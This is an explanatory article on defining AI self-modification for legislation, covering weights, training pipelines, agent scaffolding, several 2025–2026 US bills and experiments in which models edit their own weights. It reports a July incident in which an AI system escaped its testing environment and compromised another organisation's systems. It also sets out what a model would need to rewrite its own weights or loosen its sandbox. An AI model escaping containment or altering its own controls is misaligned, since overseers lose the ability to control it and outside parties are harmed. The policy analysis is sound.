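# Defining self-modification for AI safety law

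## What can change in a trained AI system

Self-modification, in the context of AI safety law, is a change that an AI system makes to something that determines its own later behaviour. Researchers have written about it since the 1960s, largely because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A legislator who wants to restrict such changes, or only require that they be reported, has to define which ones count. This is difficult because a present-day AI system has several parts that can change, and different people normally change different parts. Some changes last less than an hour, while others affect every user of a product at once.

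### The source-code picture

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This argument does not require a program that rewrites its own source code. Good assumed that the first such machine would contain an artificial neural net and learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does. He did imagine a machine improving itself, but "by acquiring new equipment".

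The idea of an AI system editing its own source code comes from a different line of work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code and could generate, edit and test them. It relied heavily on its user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules.

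The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes that user. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine whose initial code has two parts: a routine for acting in the world and a routine that searches for proofs. The code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and if its time and memory are limited, every improvement it cannot prove within those limits. No person reviews the change, because the proof replaces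 human approval.

A lawyer could define self-modification for a Gödel machine in one sentence, because code determines all of its behaviour and the machine edits that code itself. Neither is true of a model whose behaviour comes from training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes machine learning as a way for software to learn the relation between inputs and outputs "without being explicitly programmed". Engineers write the program that trains the model and the program that runs it, but the model's behaviour is encoded in a very large set of numbers. Loading a different set into the same running code produces a different assistant. There is no line of code that an engineer or the model could edit to make the assistant more honest.

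A ban on AI systems "rewriting their own source code" would be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. It would miss harmful cases, because further training can alter a model's behavior throughout without changing any code. It would also catch a coding assistant that fixes a harmless bug in the script that formats its own log files. Source code still matters, however, because some systems modify the software around the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a system of coding agents and defines self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own prompts, workflows and tools. The definition excludes the outer process that selects which agents get to modify themselves.

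### Weights

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the state's 2025 law on frontier models, defines weights in much the same way. Frontier models are highly capable general-purpose models, which statutes usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has copied the model.

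Developers train the weights in stages. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Most of the model's knowledge of language and the world comes from this stage.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as ideal answers to customers' questions. Very little data can change a model's behaviour. In its analysis of an earlier bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) for the original training of GPT-4. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, roughly 200,000 tokens,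 which is about 65 million times less data.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on examples. Each attempt is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. The meaning of "self" becomes less clear here because the model's own behaviour supplies the training data. Ren and colleagues count this as indirect self-improvement, in which the agent generates the experience and a separate optimisation procedure uses it to update the weights.

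Normally, the developer's engineers change the weights by launching a training run. Customers can sometimes order fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who has downloaded an openly released model can retrain it. A change lasts until somebody replaces the files, and it reaches every copy that loads the new version. For a hosted product, that can mean all users on the same day. Copies that other people downloaded earlier stay as they were. The weights ordinarily don't change between training runs. An article in Lawfare describes the same division between a training phase that fixes the weights and an execution phase that uses them, and warns that models able to keep learning would present regulators with different trade-offs than static models.

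### The training pipeline

The training pipeline consists of the data, code, reward signals, tests and decisions that produce a trained model's weights. The developer's research staff normally change the pipeline, and AI models already do some of the work in it, such as grading other models' answers.

A change to the training pipeline takes effect only at the next training run. If an engineer adds a reward for short answers, existing models stay the same, but the reward affects every copy of the next model, and later models too if the team keeps it. Removing the reward does not restore a model that has already trained on it, so the team would have to retrain the model or go back to an older set of weights.

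Good's scenario also belongs in the pipeline. A successor model is one that an earlier model helped to train, and the earlier model's own weights may not change in the process. Whether to call that self-modification is partly a matter of choice, but a definition that leaves it out will miss most of what worried Good. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that modifies the mechanisms by which it improves itself, in ways that carry forward into later iterations. It distinguishes this from an agent's checking its intermediate results and revising its plan during a task.

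Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, draws a related distinction between changing a low-level rule, a control rule, and the norm by which a system evaluates its own revisions. In a training pipeline, the tests and reward signals serve as that norm. An AI system that rewrote them would change what counts as an improvement from then on, which seems more serious than any single adjustment of the weights and harder to notice from outside.

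### Agent scaffolding

A model by itself takes an input and returns an output. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs agent scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that lets it act: instructions, tools, memory, permissions and the loop that calls the model. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffolding, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They use a third quantity, X, for the state of the current session, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and working notes. All three shape what the agent does next, but X normally disappears when the task ends, so they do not count a change in X as self-improvement. For example, an agent that corrects a mistake in its plan has changed only X.

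The company that deploys a product usually writes the scaffolding, and often a different company trained the model. Users also change the scaffolding through settings and standing instructions, and agents change it when they save notes to long-term memory or write themselves new tools. These changes can last for a day or for years. Most affect a single deployment, perhaps a single user's account, although a vendor that ships an update affects all of its customers.

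Ren and colleagues observe that changes to scaffolding are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights. Scaffolding changes can still alter an agent's effective behaviour substantially. The survey also distinguishes changes by what makes them, which may matter more to a drafter. An agent can change its scaffolding directly, whereas it usually only supplies material that another program uses to change the weights. Self-modification in the most literal sense therefore happens most readily in scaffolding, where people can most easily undo it.

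### Models and systems in law

Statutes usually refer to "AI models" and "AI systems" rather than to layers, and the EU's AI Act gives the providers of each different duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing definitions and finds that they distinguish the two poorly. Most official definitions derive from documents by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose own use of the terms changed between 2019 and 2024.

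One proposal defines a model as trained parameters (weights) and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the weights are part of the model. A system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a deploying company writes, is part of only the system, as is a database of documents that the model consults. The user's question is an input and is part of neither.

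Under these definitions, a rule about changes to "the model" covers the weights, and a rule about changes to "the system" covers the weights and the scaffolding. Neither term includes the training pipeline, which produces the model but isn't part of it, so a drafter who wants to cover the pipeline has to name it.

The boundary between model and system can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the output.

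The same boundary was at issue in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train to assess the risk of catastrophic harm before using or releasing them. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) pointed out that the bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. He traced the wording to a companion bill whose drafters had compiled it from earlier definitions, all of which concerned systems. He concluded that SB 1047, if read literally, covered none of the largest models, and he wanted the legislature to write "system" throughout.

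Howard had a policy reason for the drafting point. He held that nobody can reasonably guarantee a model's safety before it is part of a system, so a duty on models would in effect stop companies from releasing large ones openly. A duty on systems would fall on the people who put a model to use. He conceded that this would do nothing about a bad actor who already has the weights.

His literal reading probably goes too far, since a court that found the word "model" next to a threshold for training compute would have had little doubt what the legislature meant. He was right about the mismatch, though, and the bill also blurred the line between models and scaffolding, because its definition of "post-training modification" extended well into scaffolding. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the term covered any change to a covered model's capabilities,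 whether by fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards or combining it with other software.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, and the much narrower SB 53 followed. The argument over wording had little visible effect on the enacted SB 53, which in AGORA's copy still defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system.

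### What a statutory definition does

A definition in a statute sets the scope of any duty, ban or reporting rule that uses the defined word, but imposes no requirement by itself. For example, SB 53 requires a "frontier developer" to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", and a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Changing that threshold would change which companies must publish the report.

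Good definitions of AI are scarce. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined one hundred legal and policy definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a sundial. Under the standard that Sun and colleagues draw from the literature on legislative drafting, an official without technical training should be able to tell from the text alone whether a definition covers something, and each condition should correspond to something people can observe or document.

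How broad a definition can safely be depends on the rule that uses it. Suppose a statute defined self-modification broadly, as any change an AI system makes to something that determines its own later behaviour. An office assistant that saves a note about a user's preference for metric units would qualify. In a reporting rule, this would be a nuisance, because the agency would receive too many reports and have to issue guidance and exempt trivial cases. The agency might even prefer to start with a broad definition, because nobody knows yet which changes will matter.

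In a criminal statute, the same words would make the assistant's normal operation an offence. Prosecutors might never bring a case, but a company's liability would then depend on their discretion, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. But if a reporting rule used a definition narrow enough for a criminal offence, such as "unauthorised writing to the weights of a frontier model", the regulator would miss nearly everything that happens in the pipeline and the scaffolding.

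### Four elements of a definition

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The provision specifies what is changed (the weights), the lack of approval ("unauthorised") and the effect (death or injury), but not who or what makes the change. It would cover changes made by a thief, a careless employee or the model itself, so it is a rule about tampering in general. A definition of self-modification has to specify the actor as well as the other three elements.

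A legal definition of self-modification could cover changes to a system's weights, its training pipeline, its scaffolding and, at its broadest, the state of a single session. As the definition widens along this list, it includes more harmless cases.

It can be hard to say who or what modifies an AI system, even when the change is called self-modification. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer starts the run, the model produces behaviour, and an optimisation program updates the model's parameters. A drafter can require that the AI system make the change itself, that it initiate the change, or only that its outputs contribute to it. The last option would cover nearly all reinforcement learning as developers now practise it.

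Approval means a decision by an authorised human to allow a change. It can cover a single change or a whole class of changes. For example, an engineer who signs off once on a nightly retraining job approves hundreds of later changes without seeing any of them.

A definition of self-modification can depend on the effect of the change, which might be any difference in later behaviour, a gain in capability, the loss of a safeguard or actual harm. It can also depend on how long the change lasts and how many copies of the system it affects. A test of actual harm is the easiest to apply, but it can be used only once the harm is too late to prevent. A test of capability can be used earlier, but someone has to measure the system before and after the change.

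## How current laws and bills describe self-modification

California's SB 53 covers self-modification only through its clause on tampering with model weights. Several bills in the US Congress address it more directly, but none has become law.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026) is the mildest proposal. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would measure how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 10180 in late August 2026 with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican.

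The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), Senate bill S. 2938, would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who refused, or who deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

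Two proposals from September 2026 contain outright bans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

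Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. It would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill. The statute's wording can differ from the summary, and small differences in how a law defines a term can affect who goes to prison.

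### What changes

Hawley and Blumenthal refer to self-modification twice, first in their definition of "artificial superintelligence". The AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments and to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It must also have at least a potential capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions".

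A function is something an AI system does, so the word "functions" doesn't specify which layer of the system has to change. A change to the weights would count, as would a new tool that an agent writes for itself, and a saved note about how to handle a certain kind of request might count too. The drafters may have wanted this breadth, since they could not know which layer a future system would change, but it leaves an evaluator with no particular place to look.

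Their second reference is more concrete. The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", including an AI system that "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". These words fit scaffolding well. An agent that edits its permissions file so that it can delete records has altered an operational rule, and the file's history will show the change. The words also seem to cover a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, although nobody can locate that constraint by opening the weights file.

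The rest of the list makes this clause nearly redundant. A system is also in a loss-of-control scenario if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", even if the deviation is minor. A shop's chatbot that recommends a competitor's product against its instructions would qualify.

Khanna's summary covers changes to different things. According to Stan, the ban would apply to recursive self-improvement, and also to any model that alters its containment, its shutdown controls or its "core objectives". Containment and shutdown controls are mostly ordinary software and hardware around the model, such as a sandbox (a sealed test environment), network rules, or a process that can cut off computing power. Engineers can log every change to them and see which account made it.

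"Core objectives" are much harder to find. A regulator could read a Gödel machine's utility function in its code, but no line of code states a trained model's objectives. Its system prompt may state a task, but whatever the model tends to pursue across tasks comes from its weights. Researchers can only infer those tendencies from behaviour or from partial readings of the model's internals. Further training on customer-service examples might shift them slightly, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a core objective had changed. Sun and colleagues prefer conditions that people can observe, which would favour the part of Khanna's list about controls over the part about objectives.

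H.R. 10180 uses "self-improving" only in its title. The text refers to how far a system can "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research and development. The system under development can be any AI system, so the phrase covers the training pipeline and successor models. A rule about changes to "its own functions" might miss these, because a model can train its replacement without changing itself. The phrase would also cover a model that builds a spam filter without help. Since the bill would only produce assessments, NIST could presumably note such a case and take no further action.

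The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't depend on self-modification either. Under the House bill, as The Standard describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and developers could not deploy unreleased systems. A covered system is generally one whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. The pause covers all changes to the weights, and it could also cover changes to scaffolding if the "system" includes it. Read literally, the pause would also stop a developer from fine-tuning a model to remove a dangerous fault.

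In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman of California submitted an amendment to a House bill that would widen an existing term to include certain AI processes. Sherman lists "recursively self-improving AI" among the "indicator properties of ambition", alongside misalignment, hacking and verifiable deception. This grouping is odd because self-improvement is a way of developing a system, whereas hacking and deception are things a system does. A company could pursue self-improvement with a system that showed no ambition.

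### Who or what makes the change

Most of the sponsors express the "self" in self-modification with an adverb or adverbial phrase. Hawley and Blumenthal write "independently", Whitesides writes "autonomously", and Khanna's summary has models making changes "on their own". None of these terms makes clear whether an ordinary training run, in which an engineer, a model and an optimisation program each play a part, counts as self-modification.

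Casar has described this part of his bill in several ways. In the sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he spoke of halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that he called the banned practice "AI building AI". In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the phrase is "recursive self-improvement", which the article explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

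A company could fit one of these descriptions but not another. Suppose a model writes most of the code for its successor's training run and proposes most of the experiments, while a research team chooses among the proposals. AI is building AI at that company, but not without human input. Whether it works "instead of humans" depends on whether one counts the engineers who no longer write the code or the team that still chooses the experiments.

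Khanna, who also supports the Sanders-Casar bill, offered another version on NBC. According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he said that recursive self-improving AI "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and "can train itself". That wording would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where an automatic check can score a model's attempts. No person judges any single attempt, but a person chose the check and started the run. A court would have to decide which of these facts matters in determining whether human beings are still training the model.

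The looseness has already led supporters of the same bill to make statements that are hard to reconcile. Khanna told NBC that self-improving AI is "something we don't have the capability to do right now", but the sponsors' release states that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Rep. George Whitesides's office similarly claims in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own AI systems to run experiments, write code and drive research.

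These people probably agree about the facts. Khanna seems to mean a process with no people in it, and the others mean a process in which AI does a large share of the work. A ban in Khanna's sense might affect no company today, while a ban in the broader sense could outlaw how every leading laboratory currently works. Legislators who vote for a ban on "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would leave a court or an agency to choose between those outcomes.

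H.R. 10180 handles the problem better. On request, a developer would have to disclose information about the *extent* to which an AI system facilitated or conducted the research behind a new model, so nobody would have to decide the point at which assistance becomes self-improvement. The information could be any metric the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, such as the share of accepted code that a model wrote. NIST could track any increase, and Congress could set a threshold later if it wanted one.

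Under the pause, it does not matter whether a change came from an engineer, a customer or the model, because nobody may modify a covered system. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what happened inside an automated pipeline. That is a real advantage, but the rule stops nearly all work on large models in order to stop a small part of it.

### Whose approval counts

Two of the bills make consent depend on the developer. In S. 2938, an AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it alters rules "without authorization", but the bill does not specify who can give it. The same definition refers elsewhere to "human designers or operators", so the drafters probably had those people in mind. But a designer at the company that trained the model and an operator at the company that deployed it may disagree. For example, the operator might let an agent rewrite its own instructions when the designer's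 terms of use forbid it.

Whitesides's bill, H.R. 10180, refers to review rather than approval. It calls for an estimate of how far AI systems worked on a model "without human review". Review and approval can each happen without the other. A developer can give standing approval for nightly retraining without reviewing any single run, and a reviewer may read a change only after it has taken effect, with no power to block it. The bill leaves "review" undefined, so each developer would choose its own meaning. Letting NIST ask for the method behind the estimate partly makes up for this, though figures from two companies may still not be comparable.

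The bans would move the decision from the company to the government, so a laboratory's internal sign-off, however careful, would be no defence. According to Khanna's summary, the prohibition on self-improving models would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency also approves the activity. During the Sanders-Casar pause, no company could approve a change to its own covered system. Afterwards, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it.

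Khanna's summary covers models that change their controls "on their own", which leaves it unclear whether the ban applies when someone other than the agency approves the change. If an engineer clicks "accept" on a model's proposal to loosen its sandbox, the model arguably hasn't acted on its own. The engineer could still face criminal penalties, which the bill would create for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. Together, the two provisions would cover most cases, if someone can tell afterwards whether a person or a model was responsible.

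### Acts, capabilities and information

A rule can apply to what a system has done, what it can do, or only what its developer discloses. The loss-of-control clause in S. 2938 describes an act, and the bill also counts an attempt as an adverse incident. The bill's definition of superintelligence describes a possible capability. The AI must be able to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify its functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". With so many qualifiers, it is hard to think of a capable coding agent that would not meet this condition.

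In any case, the self-modification condition hardly changes which systems count as superintelligence under S. 2938. All three conditions must hold, so a system of moderate ability that rewrote its own weights every night would not qualify. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks could presumably write training code, so it would meet the self-modification condition almost automatically.

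The term matters very little under S. 2938, though, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. The term guides the testing programme, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent and would propose options for oversight, including nationalisation. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan summarising the test results, including what testers had learned about "automated AI development capabilities", which the bill doesn't define. The missing definition might make that part of the plan vague, but this would be tolerable.

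Sanders and Casar attach prison sentences to a similar definition, which their documents word in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, shares the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" with S. 2938. The definition there covers systems that equal or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It has no self-modification condition.

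The press release of 23 September describes superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or has enough capability to destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched people would fall outside the first part of this description, and the release does not mention easy modification. The summary's phrase about modification would extend the ban to a model that is harmless as released but that its owner, or the model itself, could make dangerous with a little further training. The developer would then have to answer for changes that nobody had yet made. Without the phrase, the ban might take effect only after the dangerous change.

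Neither wording makes self-modification a condition of superintelligence, so the sponsors have to deal with recursive self-improvement separately. Casar's statement lists it among the "dangerous AI capabilities" that the bill would halt, along with the ability to develop biochemical weapons. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, likewise describes restrictions on systems that demonstrate dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence. A rule about a capability can apply before any harm occurs, but only if someone tests for that capability. If the capability is "the capacity for AI to develop new AI", a general-purpose coding model could have it even if its developer never used the model to develop AI.

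Reports differ on whether Khanna's bill would ban the act of self-improvement or the capability for it. Stan's report describes a ban on models that "recursively self-improve", which suggests an act. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a ban on AI that is capable of improving itself. If the bill bans the act, a laboratory could legally build a model able to redesign itself and would break the law only when the model did so. A ban on the capability would apply as soon as the laboratory completed the model, perhaps before anybody there knew what it could do.

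H.R. 10180 would regulate only information, and it works through agreements that developers enter voluntarily. NIST signs memorandums of understanding with companies so that it can evaluate their models before release. The bill would forbid NIST's director to sign one with the developer of a frontier system unless it met two requirements:

- The developer must agree to disclose, if the director asks, how far AI systems did the research and development behind the model.
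- The evaluation must test the model's own ability to do AI research and development autonomously.

The first requirement covers how the company built the model, and the second covers what the model could build. The director would decide which systems count as frontier systems, so the bill needs no computing threshold. *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on the bill by the legislative tracker PRIA, describes the same requirements.

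Companies can decline to sign, which weakens the bill. A developer that already shares its models with federal evaluators might withdraw rather than reveal how much of its research it has automated, and NIST would then lose an evaluation because of the bill. A mandatory bill would avoid this problem but would be harder to pass.

### Reasons for and against

Whitesides argues that the government is "essentially flying blind" about how quickly laboratories are automating their research. His office points to a July incident that no federal agency had anticipated, in which an AI system escaped its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems. The incident shows that agencies lack visibility into laboratories, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement, since an AI system can escape a test without having changed itself. His office also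 presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Supporters of the bans start from the risk of losing control of AI. Sanders compares the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

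Khanna also argues that governments should forbid self-improving AI before any company can build it, because a later ban may come too late. This argument is strongest if the technology does not yet exist. If AI already does much of the research at some laboratories, a ban would have to reverse existing practice, and its drafters would have to decide how much automation to allow.

The Trump administration generally opposes binding rules, whatever their wording. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, although it includes measures on national security risks. Khanna's licences and the Sanders-Casar approvals directly contradict that policy. S. 2938 nearly does, because it would bar developers from deployment unless they had taken part in testing. H.R. 10180 seems the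 easiest to reconcile with the order because it requires no licence.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". A week later he argued that AI companies would police one another because a disaster would put them at risk. That risk gives a company a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin it, but much less reason to avoid harm that falls mostly on others. Hugging Face, an AI development platform, bore the harm in July after OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment.

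Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, prefers voluntary guardrails. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to understand the technology. The confusion over what "self-improving" means gives some support to his objection when it is applied to the bans. The objection does not apply to H.R. 10180 in the same way, because that bill would give the government some of the knowledge Johnson thinks it lacks.

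Critics' remaining objection is that slowing American development would weaken the country's competitive position. A pause on all changes to large models would set the country back if foreign laboratories carried on. Khanna proposes a verifiable treaty with China, which he thinks would have reason to sign because a closed society has more to fear from AI that escapes control. The two governments agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI risks. A treaty would need a definition that inspectors from both sides could apply, which "AI that can train itself" does not yet provide.

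### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

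The new majorities take their seats in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Whitesides, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bills, which would give them a chance to rewrite the definitions. Khanna appears not to have introduced his bill by December 2026.

A ban on self-improving AI would still need considerable Republican support or a change of mind from the president. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in a full House). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House superintelligence bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

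Other AI bills will compete for the same time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants his AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns shutdown powers, passed before the current Congress ends. The monitoring bill, H.R. 10180, may have a better chance than a ban because it already has a sponsor from each party and imposes no penalties.

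The table sets out the wording by element. For the Khanna and Sanders-Casar bills it follows the sponsors' summaries and press accounts.

| Provision | What changes | Who makes the change | Approval | Effect required | What the rule attaches to | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10180 (Whitesides, Harrigan) | Any AI system under research or development | An AI system, "autonomously" or to some extent | Asks how much work lacked "human review" | None | Information, through voluntary agreements | Introduced August 2026; no later action reported |
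| S. 2938, superintelligence definition | The AI's "own functions" | The AI, "independently" | Not mentioned | Could plausibly circumvent human control | A capability, as a subject for testing | In the Senate Commerce Committee at last report, June 2026 |
| S. 2938, loss-of-control definition | "Operational rules or safety constraints" | The AI system | "Without authorization"; approver unspecified | None | An act or attempt, as a subject for testing | As above |
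| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, pause | Any covered system, through training, modification or fine-tuning | Anyone | None possible until the new department has staff and rules | None | An act | In committee in both chambers |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, "AI building AI" | New AI systems | AI "instead of humans" | Not clear from the sponsors' descriptions | None stated | A capability, on Casar's account | As above |
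| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | The model's abilities, core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | The model, on its own | A federal agency, once guardrails exist | Improvement, for the self-improvement ban only | An act or a capability; accounts differ | Announced September 2026; apparently not introduced |

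## Write access to model weights

Weights seem the easiest to define of all the things a law could forbid an AI system to change, because they are numbers stored in files. A court could compare the files before and after, and an auditor could check for write access, the technical ability to change the stored numbers. These checks work well in the simplest case, where somebody overwrites a file, but less well for the methods researchers use to let models change themselves.

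### How weights are stored, loaded and updated

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). To run such a model, a server program copies the weight files from storage into the memory of specialised chips (GPUs). For every word fragment the model produces, the program reads the weights and does arithmetic with them. Ordinarily nothing in this process writes to the weights. The model outputs text, which cannot alter a file unless another program acts on it.

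Training starts from the same files, but the training program updates the weights in memory. It also stores several extra numbers for each weight, so training GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, according to Hu and colleagues. The program periodically saves the new weights to a file, but they don't affect users until an operator loads that file onto the servers.

A model that is to change its own weights therefore needs several things that an ordinary chatbot lacks:

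1. A tool that turns its text into commands.
2. An account that can read the weights and save files where the server will look for them, or a program that does this on the model's behalf.
3. A way to find better values, such as a training program with enough computing power.
4. A reload, by a person or a script, that puts the new values into service.

A developer can block the change by withholding any one of these. "Write access" in the narrow sense is only part of the second item.

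### Overwriting the running model or editing a copy

In the most literal kind of self-modification, a model would overwrite its own weights in memory while it runs. Operators have little reason to allow this. A large service runs many copies of a model, each spread over several chips, and an edit halfway through an answer could leave the copies inconsistent. It is simpler to change a separate copy, test it and switch to it.

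In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights in a programming session. The model could see its graded answers to practice maths problems, write new weight values and request up to 20 test runs. The software blocked all training, so the model had to work out each edit by reasoning. Despite the paper's title, the edits affected only the test runs, and the model making them kept its original weights throughout.

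The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included an independent check. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, apparently in large part because the model finished more answers before reaching the length limit. Smaller models from the same family did badly, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

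In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model wrote eight candidate edits to its own weights in each of five rounds. A separate program scored the candidates on 500 problems that the model could not read and merged the best one into the weights if it beat the current version. The edited model then wrote the next round's candidates. Accuracy on another 500 problems rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The third round's edit gained two answers on the scoring problems, and no candidate in the fifth round beat the current version.

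These gains are small, and some of them may be due to luck. Legally, though, this is about as clear a case of self-modification as exists, because the model wrote the change, no person had to approve the merge, and the changed model made the next change. The experiments also show that a definition should cover new weights produced without a training run. Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions took a few hours on a single GPU, so a regulator watching for large training runs would not have noticed them.

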